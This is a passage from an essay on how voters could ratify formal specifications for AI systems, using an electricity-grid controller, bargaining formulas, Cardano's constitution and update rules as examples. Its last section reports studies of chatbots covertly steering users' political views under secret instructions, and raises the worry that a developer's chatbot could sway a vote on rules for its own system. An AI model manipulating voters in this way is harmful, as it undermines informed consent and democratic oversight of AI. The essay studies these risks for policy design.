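In the electricity grid example, a parliament or regulator would begin by naming the parties bargaining over the AI controller and stating what each receives if they fail to agree (the disagreement point). Bachmann and colleagues count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public, whom campaign groups or regulators with technical expertise might represent. Their model of how a system responds to stakeholders leaves out the company that controls the system, because that company already decides how it works. A bargain can't leave out the developer as easily, because the developer has to build the controller. But once the developer is a party, the formula takes into account its ability to walk away, so the choice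 of disagreement point is political.

The parties then state their preferences. An interviewer might ask a hospital whether it would prefer ten short outages or one long one, and use many such answers to estimate how much the hospital values each limit. Ammann wants tools that help people express goals they have never put into words, or goals that several organisations each know only in part.

Some voting rules can leave people worse off for stating a preference, a defect known as the no-show paradox. Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring how often this happens in AI systems that take stakeholders' preferences as an input. Engineers could check an aggregation procedure in the same way, by rerunning the calculation without one party's answers and seeing whether that party would have done better.

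Next, a published program computes the settlement, so anyone can repeat the calculation and see how changing an input affects the result. The parties should also sign the result, which the two leaders in Cyprus never did.

Before the vote, an independent body translates the specification into ordinary language and a set of test cases. The ballot asks for a Yes or No to the whole package and states what will happen if No wins.

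If voters approve, engineers verify the controller against the version on the ballot. Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in question. People may also disagree about whether a finished system has met a threshold, and Bachmann and colleagues think this may require another collective decision.

### When the formula and the voters assume different fallbacks

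Bargaining can produce a different rule from the one the median voter prefers. Suppose the strictness of a rule, x, runs from 0 to 100. A residents' association gains x from the rule and the developer gains 100 − x. If they reach no deal, both get 0, so Nash's bargaining solution selects 50, as when two parties divide £100. The median voter prefers 70 and likes other rules less the further they are from 70.

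| What voters expect after a No | Rules the median voter would accept | Result for a rule of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The present rule of 20 stays | 20 to 100 | Passes |
| The parties renegotiate and offer 60 | 60 to 80 | Fails |

If the rule fails the vote, the parties can rerun the procedure with a floor of 60. As in the earlier 100-point example, Nash's rule then gives 60, which is what voters expected, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives about 71.

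Voters may not know which of the two will happen. If the median voter's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the outcome's distance from 70, she should reject 50 when she thinks a renegotiated 60 is more than 75 per cent likely.

The expectation can also be self-fulfilling. If voters had expected 65, they would have rejected anything lower, and the rerun would have produced 65. A campaign could therefore change the rule just by persuading voters that a stricter one was coming. The law could prevent this by fixing in advance what happens after a No vote, but a promise to rerun the procedure with a higher floor would give voters a reason to reject the first text. Keeping the present rule for two years after a No vote would make 50 easier to pass, provided voters believed the parties would wait.

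The first row of the table shows a worse problem. The formula set the developer's payoff without a deal at 0, but a No vote leaves the rule of 20 in place, which is worth 80 to the developer. The developer could sign a settlement worth 50 and then pay for the campaign against the settlement. If it foresaw during the talks that a No vote would preserve the rule of 20, it would refuse any stricter rule, and there would be no settlement to vote on.

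The remedy is to give failed talks and a failed vote the same consequence. If the law bars the controller until voters approve a specification, the developer gets 0 if either fails, so it has reason to want a Yes. Voters would then compare the rule of 50 with having no controller. This may protect them less than it seems to, because if they dislike having no controller, negotiators can win approval for a weaker rule, as in the agenda-setter model.

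The calculation also depends on honest answers. If the association is as cautious as the risk-averse agent in the earlier pie example, Nash's rule gives it a strictness of only 33. It can get 50 by claiming to value every point equally. An auditor would find this hard to detect because only the association knows its attitude to risk.

### Four things voters could ratify

Voters could approve the aggregation procedure before anyone knows its result. Voters who can't tell whether they will gain or lose have a reason to choose a fair method, and one vote could cover many later specifications. But few people could choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions without seeing what each would produce, and people who do badly under the result can object that they never agreed to it.

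The ballot could instead cover the inputs, meaning the weight of each party, the disagreement point and the limits on risk. Limits on risk suit voters well. "No more than one long hospital outage in twenty years" is a question of values that people can discuss without any mathematics. Weights are more treacherous. If the association has weight w and the developer 1 − w, the weighted version of Nash's rule maximises

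x^w × (100 − x)^(1 − w)

which gives x = 100w. A majority that wants a strictness of 70 can get it by voting for a weight of 0.7, so a vote on weights is in effect a vote on the outcome, and the developer's consent counts for much less. The disagreement point has a similar influence but looks like a technical assumption, so voters might approve it without noticing what it does. Bachmann and colleagues want decisions about weights to be democratic too, and suggest a deliberative council that experts advise.

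A vote on the specification itself comes closest to ratifying a peace agreement or a labour contract. The text contains the parties' actual concessions, and the people who negotiated it can defend it. But it is the hardest of the four to read, and voters must accept or reject its good and bad clauses together.

Finally, voters could decide whether to deploy a particular system that meets the specification. They would have test results, a price and a map of the places affected. But the developer would already have spent its money and could warn that a No vote would waste it. People might also vote based on their opinion of the company, as some Colombians probably voted based on their opinion of Santos. And there could be too many referendums to manage, since AI systems often acquire new uses and Bachmann and colleagues think each use needs its own authorisation.

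The best choice for the grid is probably a vote on the specification, with the risk limits displayed prominently and a clause on how they may be revised. Voters would then see both the result and the values behind it. Verification could decide whether to deploy the controller, unless experts disagree about whether it complies. The argument for ratifying a procedure is stronger for a technology that changes every few months, though people who approve only a procedure give weaker consent to its results.

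### How much power a vote transfers

Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels framework to describe how far an organisation has handed over decisions to the public. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Applied to the grid, it looks like this:

| Level | Who decides on the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer or regulator alone |
| 1 | The developer or regulator, after hearing the public's advice |
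| 2 | A public process writes a complete specification, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | A public process whose result the authority cannot veto |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically, for example before a new model goes into use |
| 5 | Public institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

Ratification does not fit neatly on this scale. In a ratification vote, the public can veto a rule that negotiators wrote, while at level 2 the public writes the rule itself, subject to the authority's veto. A binding vote therefore gives people the final say they have at level 3, but not the drafting role they have at level 2. Facebook's user votes reached only level 1 in practice, because turnout was far too low to bind the company.

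A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that making a result binding could lock in a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or the process is easy to manipulate. They also want outsiders to be able to understand how the process reached its result. The transfer of power can be temporary, so that a decision binds for two years, for example, or until a model passes a particular test. A temporary transfer would suit an early vote on a specification, when nobody knows how well the method works.

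### Cardano's constitution

The nearest precedent comes from Cardano, the blockchain for the cryptocurrency ada. Thousands of computers maintain this shared record of transactions. Cardano's users have twice ratified a constitution that includes rules a program can check.

Drafting Cardano's constitution took more than a year. *From Convention to ratification* (2025), by Input Output, the company that helped develop Cardano, describes 63 workshops with over 1,400 people from more than 50 countries. Each workshop elected a delegate to a convention held jointly in Buenos Aires and Nairobi in December 2024, where 60 of the 63 delegates approved the draft. Holders of ada then voted on it on the blockchain, directly or through representatives. Approval required 75 per cent of the representatives' voting power and, according to Intersect's *Cardano's delegate-endorsed Constitution*, 67 per cent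 of an interim committee. Bitcoinist's *Cardano Ratifies Its Constitution* reports the founder's figures of 85 per cent for and 6.62 per cent against. The constitution took effect on 23 February 2025.

An appendix to Cardano's constitution lists "guardrails", which limit how anyone may change the system's settings. One keeps the fee for each byte of a transaction between 30 and 1,000 millionths of an ada. When someone submits a proposal, a program called the guardrails script checks it against such limits and blocks it if it breaks them. The system records digital fingerprints of the script and the constitution together, so people can tell whether anyone has altered either.

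The script can't check every guardrail. For example, anyone changing the fees must consider whether the change would make it cheaper to overload the network, a condition the appendix labels "unquantifiable". Intersect's *Technical Rationale for Guardrails* explains that such rules need human interpretation because they are less clear-cut or depend on information from outside the blockchain. An elected committee decides whether proposals respect them. An AI specification would similarly need to separate the clauses that software can check from those that only people can judge, and visibly mark each clause that needs human judgment.

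Cardano also shows that errors can survive ratification. The current constitution defines the guardrails script as checking changes to settings and major software upgrades, but later limits its effect to changes to settings and withdrawals from the treasury. Representatives with 79 per cent of the active voting power approved this version in January 2026, according to Intersect's *Updated Cardano Constitution*. The contradiction may do little harm, because under the constitution the code in use prevails over the written guardrails if they differ. That rule would be hard to defend for an AI specification, because most voters would have read only the written version, and a mistake in the code would bind them to something they had never seen.

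Voting power on Cardano follows wealth. A representative gets one vote for each ada that holders delegate to them. Input Output finds that 1,000 of the 1.36 million people who have staked ada (committed it to help run the network) hold 57 per cent of the total. Essential Cardano puts Cardano at 0.93 on a scale where 0 means equal voting power and 1 means one representative has all of it. That is slightly more equal than the average of 0.97 for other large organisations of this kind.

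Cardano could not simply switch to one vote per person. Its *DRep Voting Power Concentration* explains that the system does not check identities, so large holders could split their voting power among several accounts to get around a cap. It also reports that power is becoming more concentrated. Weighting votes by investment makes some sense when the rules govern the investment, but it would be indefensible for a rule about who bears the risk of a blackout.

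The precedent is also limited because people drafted Cardano's guardrails in committees and workshops, without a formula that aggregated their preferences. In addition, the script checks numbers in a proposal the system already has, whereas an AI specification depends on a model of storms, power lines and human behaviour that may be wrong.

### Text that voters cannot read

Few voters could read a specification written in probabilistic logic, and a plain summary might leave out the clause that matters most. Test cases could partly solve this problem. Ballot materials might describe twenty situations and state what the specification permits in each. One might be a storm in which the controller can save a hospital's supply by cutting off a suburb for six hours. The law could make these answers binding, so that a formal text that later gave a different answer in any of the twenty would not count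 as the one voters approved.

A badly chosen set of cases can still mislead. One specification might cap the total hours without power, while another caps the hours in each district. If every test case spreads the outages evenly, the two give the same results, although only the second protects a district from taking all the cuts. Opponents of the settlement should therefore choose some of the cases. Ammann's programme is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and campaigners could use these tools too.

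One advantage of a formal specification over a peace agreement is that a computer can evaluate it, so an election authority could offer a public checker. A voter would describe a situation, and the program would calculate whether the specification allows it. Greek Cypriots who doubted a politician's account of the UN plan had no such way to test it. Somebody would still have to translate the voter's description into a formal query, and if they made a mistake, the checker would give a definite answer to a question the voter hadn't asked.

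### When the world model changes

A specification's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The grid rule limits how much the controller can raise the yearly risk of a blackout above the baseline, which is the risk if the controller does nothing. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the world model estimates the baseline at 20 in 10,000, the rule allows a total risk of 21 in 10,000. If engineers then discover that ageing lines have raised the baseline to 30 in 10,000, the same rule allows 31 in 10,000, nearly 50% more.

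Freezing the model would avoid this but keep engineers from correcting mistakes. It would be better for voters to approve an absolute ceiling, such as 25 in 10,000, alongside the relative one. Engineers could revise the model freely as long as the permitted risk stayed under that absolute ceiling. A revision that raised the permitted risk above it would trigger a new vote, and the controller would run under tighter limits or switch off in the meantime.

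Someone also has to notice if the model is wrong. Ammann proposes monitoring that would compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs and flag any that don't fit. The specification should name who receives these warnings and how quickly they must act, because a developer that would lose money by switching off the controller has a reason to call them false alarms.

### Updates that outpace the vote

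Developers can release a new model long before officials could organise a referendum on it. Even Cardano, which votes electronically, needed more than five months to amend its constitution. According to CardanoCube's *DRep Votes* (2025), a first proposal from August 2025 expired that September, and a second, which the sponsors had revised in response to feedback and submitted in October, also expired. The third succeeded in January.

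If voters ratify the specification and not the model, each new version of the model needs only a new proof that it complies. The specification will still need changes, and Cardano limits the power to make them. Representatives can move the transaction fee anywhere between its two limits by an ordinary decision, but to move the limits they have to amend the constitution, which takes at least 65 per cent of the active voting power. A grid regulator could have similar freedom to adjust a cap on short outages between, say, two and four hours a year.

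The range has to be measured from the values voters originally approved. Otherwise, a regulator allowed to loosen the cap by 10 per cent of its current level each year could nearly double it in seven years.

Other events could start a new vote automatically, as at level 4 of the Democracy Levels framework:

- The developer wants to use the system for a new purpose.
- The permitted risk passes the ceiling.
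- A serious accident occurs that the test cases did not anticipate.
- The approval reaches its expiry date, perhaps after four years.

Too many triggers for a vote would exhaust voters, and turnout among Hollywood's writers and actors suggests that interest fades when a vote seems routine. A legislature or a citizens' panel could make the less important decisions.

Emergency changes need separate rules. Cardano normally expects a proposal to change a critical setting to be published 90 days before it is submitted for a vote, but allows a shorter period during a severe fault. It also requires a plan for undoing every change. For example, operators must reverse a change to the network as soon as possible if more than 5 per cent of blocks take over 4.5 seconds to spread during any six-hour period. A specification for the grid could let engineers tighten a limit at once and require them to restore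 the previous version if outages rose. Loosening a limit in an emergency is more dangerous, so the change should lapse after a few weeks unless the ratifier confirms it.

A new version of the specification also affects systems that complied with the old one. When Cardano's amended constitution took effect, at least one pending request for treasury money no longer met its requirements, according to Intersect. A developer would want to know in advance how long a controller certified under the old specification could keep running.

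### People who live elsewhere

If the grid were connected to a neighbouring country's, a controller could meet its specification during a storm by cutting exports, which would prevent blackouts at home but cause them abroad. Voters at home might not know they had approved this.

Bachmann and colleagues admit that global supply chains make it harder to identify and involve everyone affected. Letting the neighbouring country vote separately would protect its people. But for a chatbot used in a hundred countries, requiring every country's approval would almost certainly produce no specification. A narrower veto is more practical. The specification could set a limit on the risk to each country and require a country's consent only for a change that raised its own limit.

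Where there is no common electoral roll, a randomly chosen panel could represent people across borders. Ovadya and colleagues favour deliberative processes partly because they can work for a population of any size, including the whole world. A panel can discover objections that the negotiators missed, but its approval would carry less authority than a vote because it cannot consent for the millions who were not on it.

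### Voters who consult the systems they are regulating

Voters deciding on an AI rule may ask a chatbot what the rule means and how to vote. The company that makes the chatbot may be a party to the settlement, or stand to gain from its defeat.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds on ten British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had researched the questions in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, which suggests that it came from the amount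 of information the AI could supply. In a dispute over a technical specification, an AI would have plenty of claims to present that voters can't easily check.

Both sides in a campaign could use AI, but perhaps not equally good AI, since a developer fighting a rule would have its own best model. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that some models were much more persuasive than others.

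These experiments placed people in a persuasive conversation, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants had an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. If the proposal had been on a ballot, this would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance. One openly persuasive conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. The subject rarely came up, and 40 per cent of those with the biased assistant never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

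That result is only partly reassuring for a referendum, because voters would raise the subject themselves. In a smaller test that matches this situation more closely, Velez and colleagues paid participants in the same study to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to be positive about social media with some people and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the difference remained three weeks later.

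Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked seven AI services common questions about voting and candidates. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. The services failed to answer 32 per cent of such questions in Spanish and 14 per cent of the same questions in English. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were also recommending candidates. Answers about a formal specification could well be less accurate than answers about polling dates, which are simple facts that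 officials publish.

Labelling AI-written material is unlikely to help much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer.

A ban on covert instructions would address the deliberate cases. During the campaign, developers could be required to publish any instructions their chatbots have about the vote and to let auditors ask the chatbots the same questions from many accounts. The public checker would help with honest mistakes. Chatbots could use it to answer questions about what the specification permits, and auditors could compare the chatbots' answers with the checker's results and publish each company's error rate before polling day. No program could check a chatbot's advice on whether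 the permitted risks are worth taking, so voters would need to hear that argument from people they already trust on both sides.
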